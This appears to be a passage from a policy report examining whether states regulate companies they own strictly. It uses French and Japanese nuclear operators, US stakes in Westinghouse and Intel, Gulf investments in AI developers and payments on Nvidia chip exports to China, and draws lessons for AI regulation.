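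ASN had also imposed large costs on EDF before the crisis. In the winter of 2016–17 it required checks on 12 reactors because excess carbon in the steel of some steam generators could have made them break suddenly. In 2019 it said EDF had to repair faulty welds at its new Flamanville reactor, which considerably delayed the opening. The state owned more than 80% of EDF both times.

### What the shutdowns cost, and the pressure to restart

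EDF's French reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, almost 82 less than in 2021 and the lowest output since 1988. To supply its customers, the company had to buy electricity at very high prices. EDF's *2022 Annual Results* (2023) put the cost of the lost nuclear output, most of it due to the corrosion, at €29.1 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. EDF made a net loss of €17.9 billion, of which about €15 billion fell to the state as owner of 84% of the shares.

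The government added €8.2 billion to EDF's loss by limiting electricity prices and making the company sell more of its power to rival suppliers at a low fixed price. EDF sued the state over the forced sales, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages*, but France's highest administrative court rejected its appeal. An owner interested only in profit would not have imposed these measures. Ministers were more worried about blackouts and household bills than about the value of the state's shares, so the conflict of interest in 2022 came mainly from the country's need for electricity.

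On 2 September, with 32 reactors offline, energy minister Agnès Pannier-Runacher announced that EDF had committed to restart all of them that winter and that the government would check its progress weekly (S&P Global, 2022). Although she was addressing EDF rather than the regulator, a promised date makes it harder for a regulator to refuse a restart. In mid-February, 13 of the 56 reactors were still offline. Doroszczuk blamed the delays on shortages of qualified welders and materials, and denied that ASN had ever held up EDF's work.

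Antoine Armand, the member of parliament who led the inquiry's work, asked whether ASN should also consider how a closure would affect the energy supply, for example if France had to import coal-fired electricity. Doroszczuk replied that international rules require safety oversight to be strictly separate from energy policy. ASN had warned since 2013 that France needed spare generating capacity so that officials would never have to choose between safety and maintaining the electricity supply. The government did not follow this advice in time.

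ASN did make one concession in the summer of 2022, when rivers were unusually warm. It agreed to exempt some plants from the normal environmental limits so they could keep running. The exemptions put river life at some risk but did not relax the rules on reactor safety. This suggests that a regulator with few alternatives will relax rules first where the possible harm is smaller.

State ownership may have made the shutdowns easier. EDF raised €3.15 billion in new capital in 2022, most of it from the state, and its lenders knew that the government would not let it fail. A private company with the same losses could have told the regulator that more closures would bankrupt it, much as Philip Morris did in Illinois. A government-backed AI company could likewise afford a long delay, at taxpayers' expense.

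### The 2025 merger of the French authority and its experts

During the corrosion crisis, ASN relied on a separate public body, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), for much of its technical analysis. By November 2022 the institute had delivered four opinions on the cracks, including on the strength of the pipes and the chemistry of their water. In February 2023 the government announced a plan to merge the two bodies. The National Assembly rejected the plan that spring, but parliament passed a revised version in 2024, and the merged authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

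IRSN staff went on strike against the merger. Opponents pointed out that the institute published its own opinions, so outsiders could see when the regulator had decided against its experts' advice. Norway's Council on Ethics provided the same kind of check until 2025. Inside a single organisation, managers can settle such disagreements before anyone else hears of them. Critics also feared that a reorganisation would distract or drive away scarce specialists just when President Macron wanted to build at least six new reactors and keep the old ones running longer.

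The merger also has a reasonable defence. Doroszczuk had told the inquiry that the American and Japanese regulators employ their own experts, and that ASN did not control the budget for the expert work it needed. Some of ASN's cases took longer when the institute was short of staff. ASN's director general, Olivier Gupta, argued in its *Un contrôle à la hauteur des enjeux* (2023) that the authority already made many decisions without outside help and that its credibility depended on having this expertise. The 2024 law requires the new body to keep expert assessment separate from decision-making and to publish the assessments.

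ASNR now controls its own expertise but has lost an outside check. It will first be tested when its experts want to stop a reactor that the government badly needs. The strict decisions of 2022 were made under the old arrangement, so they do not show how the new one will work.

### Japan's regulator before 2011

Before the Fukushima disaster, TEPCO was a private company, and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency's officials could move from inspecting reactors to encouraging companies to build them.

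In 2000 an engineer told the government that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. Officials passed his identity to the company, and the public did not learn of the falsification for two years. TEPCO then had to close all 17 of its reactors for checks, so even this regulator could be strict after a scandal. But the parliamentary commission that investigated Fukushima found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant. The regulator did not make TEPCO fix the problem. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power, and three reactors melted down. The commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

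The state owned almost no shares in the operator, yet regulated it very badly. The ministry had a policy to defend, and its inspectors knew less than the company did. Selling a public stake would not have removed either problem.

### TEPCO under state control

In July 2012 a state-backed fund put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and received just over half of the votes. The government wanted to keep TEPCO in business because the company has to compensate the people it displaced and dismantle the ruined reactors. By the end of 2023 the government expected the Fukushima disaster to cost ¥23.4 trillion, and TEPCO planned to set aside about ¥500 billion a year for it. The government hoped to recover about ¥4 trillion of clean-up costs by eventually selling its TEPCO shares at a profit.

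Both plans depend heavily on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, which has seven reactors and a capacity of about 8 gigawatts on Japan's west coast. TEPCO estimated that restarting each reactor there would improve its annual earnings by roughly ¥100 billion. The state therefore has a financial interest in the plant as an owner and as the creditor of last resort for Fukushima, and it also wants the electricity.

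Two months after the state took control of TEPCO, a new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old agency. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes its decisions independently. Parliament must approve the NRA's five commissioners, who serve five-year terms. The law that created the NRA also restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so inspectors have less reason to please a future employer.

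### The ban on operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The NRA approved the safety design of units 6 and 7 in 2017. In September 2020 a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the plant's central control room. The NRA then learned that equipment for detecting intruders had been broken in several places for months, without adequate substitutes. It gave the failures its most serious rating, and on 14 April 2021 it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. TEPCO could not load or run a reactor until the NRA lifted the order.

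In August 2022, with energy prices high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida named units 6 and 7 among the reactors he wanted to restart from the summer of 2023. The NRA reviewed TEPCO's progress in May 2023, found that four of 27 points still needed work, and kept the ban. It lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, after further inspections. The NRA checked the improvements itself, which Norway's oil regulator often failed to do with Statoil.

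If both reactors could otherwise have run throughout the ban, the order cost TEPCO about ¥540 billion, a little more than a year of its planned payments for Fukushima. The actual cost was probably much lower, because TEPCO had not finished the safety work at unit 7 and did not yet have local consent. The order was still a strong measure against a company whose profits the government needed.

### The restart and later concessions

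After the NRA lifted the ban, TEPCO waited another two years for Niigata prefecture, where the plant is, to agree to the restart. By custom, Japanese utilities do not restart a reactor without the governor's consent, although no law requires it. Niigata's governor agreed in November 2025 and its assembly backed him in December. TEPCO started unit 6 in January 2026, stopped it within about a day because of an alarm in the control-rod equipment, and started it again in February.

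The prefecture does not receive TEPCO's profits, and most of the plant's electricity goes to the Tokyo area, so its leaders had less reason than the national government to hurry. But they agreed to the restart before all the emergency preparations were complete. In November 2026, work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, and none of the 88 planned improvements to evacuation routes was finished, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

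The NRA has also become more accommodating in some respects. In February 2023 it approved rules that let reactors run for more than 60 years. The vote was four to one, although the NRA normally decides unanimously. The dissenting commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new science nor safety justified the change. NRA staff had held unannounced meetings with industry ministry officials while the ministry was preparing the policy.

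Japan requires each reactor to have a backup control facility that would keep working after a terrorist attack. In 2020 a privately run reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its facility was not finished on time. In August 2026 the NRA instead extended the deadlines, which prevented at least one shutdown (Ziegler, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*, 2026). The extension helped operators in general, so it is not evidence that the NRA favoured TEPCO. TEPCO's unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was still idle in November, and delays in building its anti-terror facility had delayed its start by more than another year (Haberler, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*, 2026).

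A general need for electricity explains these concessions better than a wish to protect the state's shares, since the NRA made them for private operators as well. They also suggest that regulators become less strict as time passes after an accident. By 2026, 15 years had passed since Fukushima. Oil regulators at Valdez, Alaska, had relaxed after only 12 years without a major spill.

### The US government's share in Westinghouse

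In October 2025 the US government agreed to share in the future gains of Westinghouse, which designed all five reactors completed in the United States since 1989. Two Canadian companies, Brookfield and Cameco, own Westinghouse. The government also agreed to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors and to "facilitate the permitting and approvals", according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield, Cameco team with US government for AP1000 deployment*.

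In return, the government will receive 20% of what Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. This right takes effect only once the government makes a final decision to invest and signs contracts for the $80 billion of reactors. If Westinghouse paid out $1 billion a year, the government would receive nothing for more than 17 years.

A stock market listing could bring the gain forward. If by 2029 a listing would probably value Westinghouse at $30 billion or more, the government may require one and convert its right into an option on shares, as Hogan Lovells' *US government announces game changing nuclear partnership with Westinghouse, Brookfield and Cameco* explains. The option would be worth roughly 20% of the company's value above $17.5 billion:

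| Value of Westinghouse | Value of the government's option | Loss to the government if the company's value fell by $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $30 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $60 billion | $8.5 billion | $1 billion |

Westinghouse filed draft papers for a listing on 31 July 2026 (Camacho, 2026, *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO*). In October South Korea was still negotiating to fund the reactors under a non-binding framework (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026, *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S*), so the government's right had probably not yet taken effect.

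Critics worry that the government now gains from licences that its own safety regulator issues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license every commercial reactor, and Nuclear Engineering International's *US govt signs Westinghouse NPP plan* reports that the companies expect the government to use its "financial, regulatory, policy and diplomatic tools" for the partnership. Help with approvals is thus part of what the government gives in exchange for its share. Neither France nor Japan promised such help when it took over its operator.

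Supporters answer that the public should share in profits that its money makes possible. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the companies' announcement named "the American people" among those who would benefit. Supporters can also point out that the NRC approved the AP1000, the design Westinghouse wants to build, long before the deal, and that two AP1000 reactors already run in Georgia. Reviewing a known design faster need not make the review weaker, and the NRC would still have to examine each new site and check construction quality.

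The pressure on the NRC began before the agreement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. The NRC's latest step in carrying out the order was to propose a broad overhaul in 2026 of how it licenses and oversees reactors, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

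The NRC has also moved faster for companies in which the government has no stake. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming months ahead of the original schedule. The government helps to pay for that reactor but owns no part of TerraPower. There is no evidence so far that the NRC has treated Westinghouse more gently than its competitors. The administration wanted more reactors before it acquired a stake in Westinghouse, so the stake cannot have caused the campaign for faster licensing. But it could make the campaign harder to stop, because even a later president with less enthusiasm for nuclear power would have an option worth billions to protect if the NRC found a serious fault in the AP1000.

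### What protected the strict regulators

The French and Japanese authorities had several protections in common, but they did not all matter equally.

| | France's ASN in 2022 | Japan's NRA | Japan's regulator before 2011 | US NRC in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Single six-year terms | Five-year terms | Officials of the industry ministry | Five-year terms, but the president dismissed a commissioner |
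| Funding | State budget; no control of its experts' budget | State budget | Industry ministry's budget | Mostly fees from companies, within a limit set by Congress |
| Separate from the promoters of nuclear power | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but under orders to encourage new reactors |

A fixed term allowed Doroszczuk to refuse the Cattenom 1 restart during an energy crisis without risking his job. A single term is better still, because a commissioner cannot win reappointment by pleasing the government. In the United States, Hanson also had a fixed term, but it did not protect him when the president was willing to ignore it.

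An independent budget seems to have mattered less. ASN and the NRA were strict even though their governments propose their budgets and parliament approves them. The NRC gets most of its money from fees on the companies it regulates, but it was under heavier political pressure than either. A government can still give a fee-funded regulator new orders or new leaders.

Publishing findings probably did more to protect the regulators. ASN put its inspection letters and its demands to EDF on its website, and the NRA holds most of its meetings in public. A minister who wanted Cattenom 1 running would have had to explain why two cracked welds were safe when the regulator had publicly said otherwise. Nuclear regulators have an advantage over AI regulators because they can cut out a pipe and measure the crack. An AI regulator that suspects a model is dangerous will often have only test results that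 experts interpret differently and that the company may consider secret. Publishing those results would protect the regulator less.

The memory of Fukushima helped both the French and Japanese authorities because it made the damage from an accident easy to imagine. But an accident alone does not produce a strict regulator. When an accident at a Japanese nuclear fuel plant killed two workers in 1999, the government responded by creating an agency inside the industry ministry. That agency later failed at Fukushima. After 2011 Japan changed who appointed the regulators and where they could work next, and those changes remained after public alarm faded.

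France and Japan show that a state can impose heavy safety costs on a company it owns, even when it urgently needs what the company produces. In both countries, the officials who decided about safety did not answer to the ministers who needed the electricity. But these are only two countries, and their regulators could draw on decades of engineering knowledge that no AI regulator has. Statistical studies that compare many publicly and privately owned plants can better show whether the two countries are typical.

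## Governments that already hold stakes in AI and chip companies

Governments have owned parts of AI and chip companies for a much shorter time than they have owned nuclear operators. Abu Dhabi's main AI investment fund dates from 2024, and Gulf states own small parts of the leading AI developers. The US government has owned shares in the chipmaker Intel since August 2025. It also owns shares in some quantum computing companies and takes a percentage of certain chip sales to China. The arrangement on chip sales matters most for safety regulation because it gives the government income when it relaxes a security control.

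### Gulf funds with shares in AI developers

MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in three competing American AI developers. In the first five months of 2026, it joined a $20 billion funding round at xAI, co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic and a $122 billion round at OpenAI, and joined another Anthropic round of $65 billion, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). These amounts include money from all investors, so they don't show how much MGX invested.

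The best indication of the size of MGX's stake in Anthropic comes from Anthropic's stock market listing in November. An MGX spokesperson said the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Anthropic was then worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press, so the gain alone equals about 1.1% of the company's value. The whole holding is worth more, because the gain excludes what MGX paid for the shares.

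Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and xAI's round in January 2026. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX.

| Investor | Government behind it | AI developers | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Gain of about $20 billion by November 2026 |
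| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI; xAI, now part of SpaceX | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic; xAI, now part of SpaceX | Undisclosed |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $3 billion invested |

Some of MGX's profit will go to investors outside Abu Dhabi. The firm closed a $49 billion AI fund in 2026, with some of the money coming from pension funds and other large institutions, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. Outside investors could make the firm harder to use for political purposes, but they also expect it to protect their returns.

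### One chairman for Abu Dhabi's fund, AI company and policy council

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX, as 卜 notes. He is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Abu Dhabi, and a brother of the UAE's president. He also chairs G42, the national AI company, which builds data centres and develops AI models. G42 and Mubadala, another state investor, were the founding partners of MGX.

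In January 2024 Abu Dhabi created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to set the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council, and he also leads a company that must follow its rules and a fund that profits from the industry.

The UAE's AI rules are fairly light. By the end of 2025 the country had no general law on the safety of advanced AI models and no regulator with powers like the European Commission's. It had a data protection law from 2021 and a non-binding charter from 2024 whose principles include safety and human oversight. Dubai's financial free zone has binding rules on how AI systems handle personal data, but they do not cover dangerous capabilities.

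G42 signed the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in 2025 it published a framework for testing whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks. If G42 broke that framework, the officials best placed to object would work under the company's chairman.

Unlike Norway with oil and Japan with nuclear power, Abu Dhabi has not separated these roles for AI. But its light rules are weak evidence that the investments influenced policy, because the UAE wanted to attract AI companies well before MGX existed, and many governments without AI shares have no AI safety law either. Abu Dhabi has a conflict of interest, but there is no known case in which the council spared a company because of a public stake.

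### Why the Gulf holdings are a limited test

The developers in which MGX holds shares are American, so the UAE cannot inspect Anthropic's offices or delay the worldwide release of an OpenAI model. It could keep a model out of its own market of about 11 million people, which would cost the developer and MGX very little.

The UAE has real power over computing. G42, the national AI company, is building a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. An order to stop work there could hurt G42, the emirate's economic plans and OpenAI, which MGX partly owns. Such a decision would test the effect of state ownership on safety regulation much better than a rule about chatbots would, but none has come up yet.

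The United States holds most of the power to regulate these developers but receives none of MGX's profits. If an American safety order cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or $175 billion, an investor with 1.1% would lose about $1.9 billion. Abu Dhabi would have reason to complain to Washington as a foreign investor, but the US government would have no such loss of its own.

The Gulf's experience is weak evidence about governments that own companies they can also stop. It is more useful as a warning that one official can hold overlapping posts. If an American president appointed one official to run a public AI fund and oversee model testing, the United States would have copied Abu Dhabi's arrangement, but with far more power over the companies than Abu Dhabi has.

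### A French stake and the European rules

France's situation is closer to America's because France has its own leading developer. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has held a small stake in the Paris company Mistral since 2023. Varghese reports that the bank is also a partner with Mistral and MGX in a plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France.

In November 2023, months after Bpifrance invested in Mistral, France opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the European Union's planned AI Act, preferring codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. Germany and Italy took the same position in a joint paper with France, though neither had a comparable national holding in Mistral. France's position is consistent with the stake having made it protective of Mistral, but a wish to have a successful European AI company is enough to explain the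 position of all three countries.

The final law contained binding duties anyway, and the European Commission enforces them. The Commission receives none of Bpifrance's profits, and French ministers cannot order it to drop a case. Enforcement by a higher level of government can therefore separate the owner from the regulator without reorganising the lower level, but an American federal fund would have no such authority above it.

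### The American stake in Intel

On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. This gave the government 9.9% of the company. The government had already awarded Intel the money, but Intel had to issue the shares to receive it. Of the total, $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

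The US government's stake in Intel is passive, with no board seat or special right to information, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, since a sale would let the government buy cheap shares at the other shareholders' expense.

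By April 2026 Intel had 5,026 million shares outstanding (Intel, 2026), so the government's 433.3 million shares had become about 8.6% of the company. The value of those shares has changed far more than the percentage, based on prices in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026).

| Date | Share price | Value of the stake | Gain over cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, purchase price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion | None |
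| June 22, 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion |

President Trump follows these gains and exaggerates them. On July 2 he told CNBC that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". His interest in the gains gives him a reason to protect Intel's share price, even though his government cannot direct the company through its board.

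The later fall of $37 billion equals about $109 for every American resident. No household would have noticed, because nobody receives a dividend that depends on Intel. Phillips points out that the federal government can wait out such a swing because it doesn't rely on the stake to pay its bills. Intel is therefore a test of how pride in an investment affects a government, without the budget dependence that mattered in the tobacco states or the voter pressure that a large citizen dividend could create.

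### How the government obtained the Intel shares

Papers from a shareholder lawsuit describe the talks. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), which relays a WIRED investigation, reports that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's chief financial officer not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. According to a summary for Intel's directors, Shapiro accepted their right to refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Earlier that month Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China.

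The minutes of Intel's board described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, says the directors gave in to extortion, while Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Paisner filed the case in federal court in Delaware on April 10, 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), and the next hearing is on December 10.

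If the papers are accurate, the government used its power over a company to get a stake. The usual worry is the reverse, that a stake will weaken the government's use of its power, but both can happen. A company that hands over shares under pressure may reasonably expect better treatment afterwards, and Shapiro's remark about customers suggested that it would get some. The American Action Forum's *AI* had warned that buyers might choose a government-backed AI company for political reasons rather than for its products. Shapiro's remark suggests that officials had seen this as a selling point.

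As part of its deal with Intel, the government gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in profits linked to it. Intel said this would make its capital permanent. The right to reclaim the grant was a way to hold Intel to its promises about building factories, so the government gave up some control in exchange for ownership. That control was unrelated to preventing accidents.

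Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel shares, and American antitrust authorities cleared the purchase that December. As an Intel shareholder, the US government gained from an investment that its own officials had to approve. But Nvidia was buying only about 4% of Intel, and authorities usually allow such small purchases, so the approval is not evidence of special treatment. No safety or security ruling on Intel is known to have changed because of the government's stake.

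The Commerce Department is still an awkward place for the Intel stake. It negotiated the stake, but it also licenses exports of advanced chips and houses the government's AI testing centre. At the November price, a department export rule that cut Intel's value by 10% would reduce the company's value by about $28 billion and the value of the government's shares by about $2.4 billion. The government would lose the same amount whether its stake was passive or active.

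### Stakes in quantum computing companies

The US government also owns shares in quantum computing companies, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. It often got its corporate holdings in exchange for federal money that originally came with no demand for ownership. The government acquired them under the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, or by converting federal loans into shares, according to the American Action Forum. It also has a conditional share in the nuclear company Westinghouse.

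Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. A powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects banking and government communications. The Commerce Department has controlled exports of advanced quantum computers since 2024, and its standards agency publishes the encryption methods meant to resist them.

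The department may therefore have to decide whether a company partly owned by the federal government can sell its machines abroad. A refusal could matter a great deal to a small company with few customers, although the government's loss would be tiny compared with its Intel holding. So far, there is evidence that the government's stakes in quantum companies and Intel create an incentive, but not that they have changed a decision.

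### A share of chip sales to China

The arrangement with Nvidia and its competitor AMD gives the government a stake without any shares. For several years the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power available to the country's AI developers and military. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with those restrictions. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed that decision about three months later.

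| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration stops exports of the H20 |
| July 2025 | It tells Nvidia that sales can resume |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the permitted chips |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved customers, for 25% |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department changes its licensing rules, and Trump imposes a tariff that collects the 25% |
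| August 2026 | H200s reach China under Chinese import licences |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping the chips to China |

Trump set the percentage by bargaining with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Huang's recollection that the president asked for 50% of the H200 proceeds. Huang proposed 15%, and Trump decided on 25%. They had also bargained over the earlier H20 deal. Trump said in August 2025 that he had wanted 20% in return for his approval and that Huang had talked him down to 15%.

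A quarter of revenue is a larger share of profit. If Nvidia would otherwise make $50 in pre-tax profit on every $100 of these sales, the government's $25 is half of that profit. The government would then have about the same financial interest in these sales as an owner of half the company, the share that Senator Sanders wants the government to hold in AI developers.

### Whether the payments are legal

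The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo rather than the cost of harbour services. A payment of 15% of revenue looks even more like a tax, since the companies get only permission to sell in return. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also prohibits fees for processing export licence applications.

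The government's best defence in 2025 was that the companies had agreed to pay, which is a weak defence when the alternative is losing the licence. But Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue, and neither wanted to risk its sales by suing. At the end of August 2025, Nvidia said the government had not yet published a regulation to put the 15% payment into effect.

The 25% has a firmer legal basis because it is a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the January 2026 licensing rules require independent testing in the United States before they go to China. A proclamation that Trump signed the same month puts a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and an AMD equivalent, when they enter the country. Critics can still argue that a tariff aimed at goods on their way to China is effectively an export tax, and no court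 had settled the point by early December 2026.

### The case for and against charging for permission

Administration officials argued that the H20 was an outdated chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology instead of pushing them towards Chinese suppliers. They defended sales of the H200, a far better chip, by pointing to safeguards such as customer vetting, testing and limits on volume. Trump presented the payment as a benefit to taxpayers. Huang told lawmakers that the president saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States.

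Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, replied that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". Critics argue that a payment does not make dangerous chips safer, and that the government has no security reason to restrict harmless ones.

A charge on chip sales is a reasonable middle position if each chip adds a little to China's military strength. Like a pollution tax, it could discourage the least valuable sales and compensate the public for the risk from the rest. But the charge would have to reflect an estimate of the harm. Nothing in Huang's account suggests that anyone made one, and a rate based on such an estimate would hardly have fallen from 50% to 25% in a conversation with the seller.

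### How much the government has earned

So far the income is small. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped very few H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also limiting purchases. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August it let in some chips for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, but required each company to keep most of the chips the US had approved for it outside mainland China.

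Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, before shipments stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25% share of that is $600 million. Even if the government received that much every quarter, the money would make up less than 0.05% of its total revenue, so no budget depends on these sales.

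The potential income is much larger. Huang puts the Chinese market that Nvidia has left at about $100 billion a year. A 25% share would be $25 billion a year, more than twice what the Minerals Management Service usually collected from oil, gas and other minerals before Deepwater Horizon. To earn that much, the government would probably have to allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as well. Huang said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if asked to pay the same 25% on those.

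### Whether the payments changed licensing decisions

The government announced the H20 reversal a month before the 15% agreement, so the prospect of payment was probably not the original reason for it. But Nvidia received its first H20 licences only in August, at about the time it agreed to pay, which suggests that the payment had become a condition for carrying out the reversal.

Trump announced the permission to sell the H200 and the payment together. By his account and Huang's, he treated approval as something to sell. This is the closest link between public income and a relaxed control among the current American holdings. He might still have allowed the sales without payment, because Nvidia had lobbied for access to China for years, the two governments had just agreed a trade truce, and some officials believed that exports would slow China's chip industry.

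Later events fit the worry about weak regulation. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On November 19, a House committee released files showing approvals for nearly 580,000 of the chips. The committee said the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.

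Kessler may have been carrying out the president's policy. The money goes to the Treasury, not his bureau, so his staff gained nothing from an approval. The president wanted both the exports and the income, and an official would hurry in the same way for either reason. A comparison with similar chips that earn the government nothing might tell the two motives apart, but the tariff applies to the main chips that the new rules were written for.

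Government revenue has therefore become part of a security decision, but how much it affects that decision on its own is unknown. Its influence could grow if the government also bought Nvidia shares, because the government would then profit from each permitted sale to China both through the tariff and as a shareholder. Trump told the New York Post in early December that he had thought about taking a stake, and Semafor reported that White House officials considered the idea serious, although Trump had not yet raised it with Nvidia.

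## Statistical studies of governments regulating what they own

The United States has only one policy on chip sales to China, so nobody can observe what its officials would have done without the income. In older industries, researchers have compared thousands of facilities or followed many countries or provinces through the same years. These comparisons can show whether a pattern is common, which the histories of Alaska, Norway or EDF cannot.

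### Clean air and drinking water in the United States

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examines whether publicly owned facilities break environmental law more often than private ones, and whether regulators punish them less. The study covers 3,102 power plants (11% publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18%) under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities (89%) under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It adjusts for differences such as past violations, local incomes, state and year.

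They expected public bodies to do worse because of their managers' incentives. A private company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a city water utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges. A public body also has less to lose from a violation, since it rarely has competitors who could take its customers, and its political allies may get it an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation.

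Fines work poorly on public bodies. A fine on a private company reduces its owners' profits, but when a regulator fines a city's water utility, the residents it is trying to protect end up paying. The regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the utility either, because the city needs water. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put the US Navy out of business. A regulator that expects a penalty to achieve little, or to be overturned on appeal, has less reason to impose one.

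| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air violation during the year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | Almost no difference | No |
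| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities commit more violations is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them leniently. Regulators responded to air violations at public plants and hospitals about as often as at private ones, but were less willing to impose fines. That fits the argument about fines better than general leniency. Konisky and Teodoro argued that the difference in formal action on water is still evidence, because their data cover nearly every large utility rather than a sample. But a difference can arise by chance even in complete records.

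Public facilities may also differ from private ones in ways the study could not measure. For example, a public hospital may have older buildings or take patients whom others turn away. When the researchers included every type of large air polluter, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. But they thought that states that failed to report water violations were more likely to overlook those of public utilities, which would mean the true gap is larger than the one they measured.

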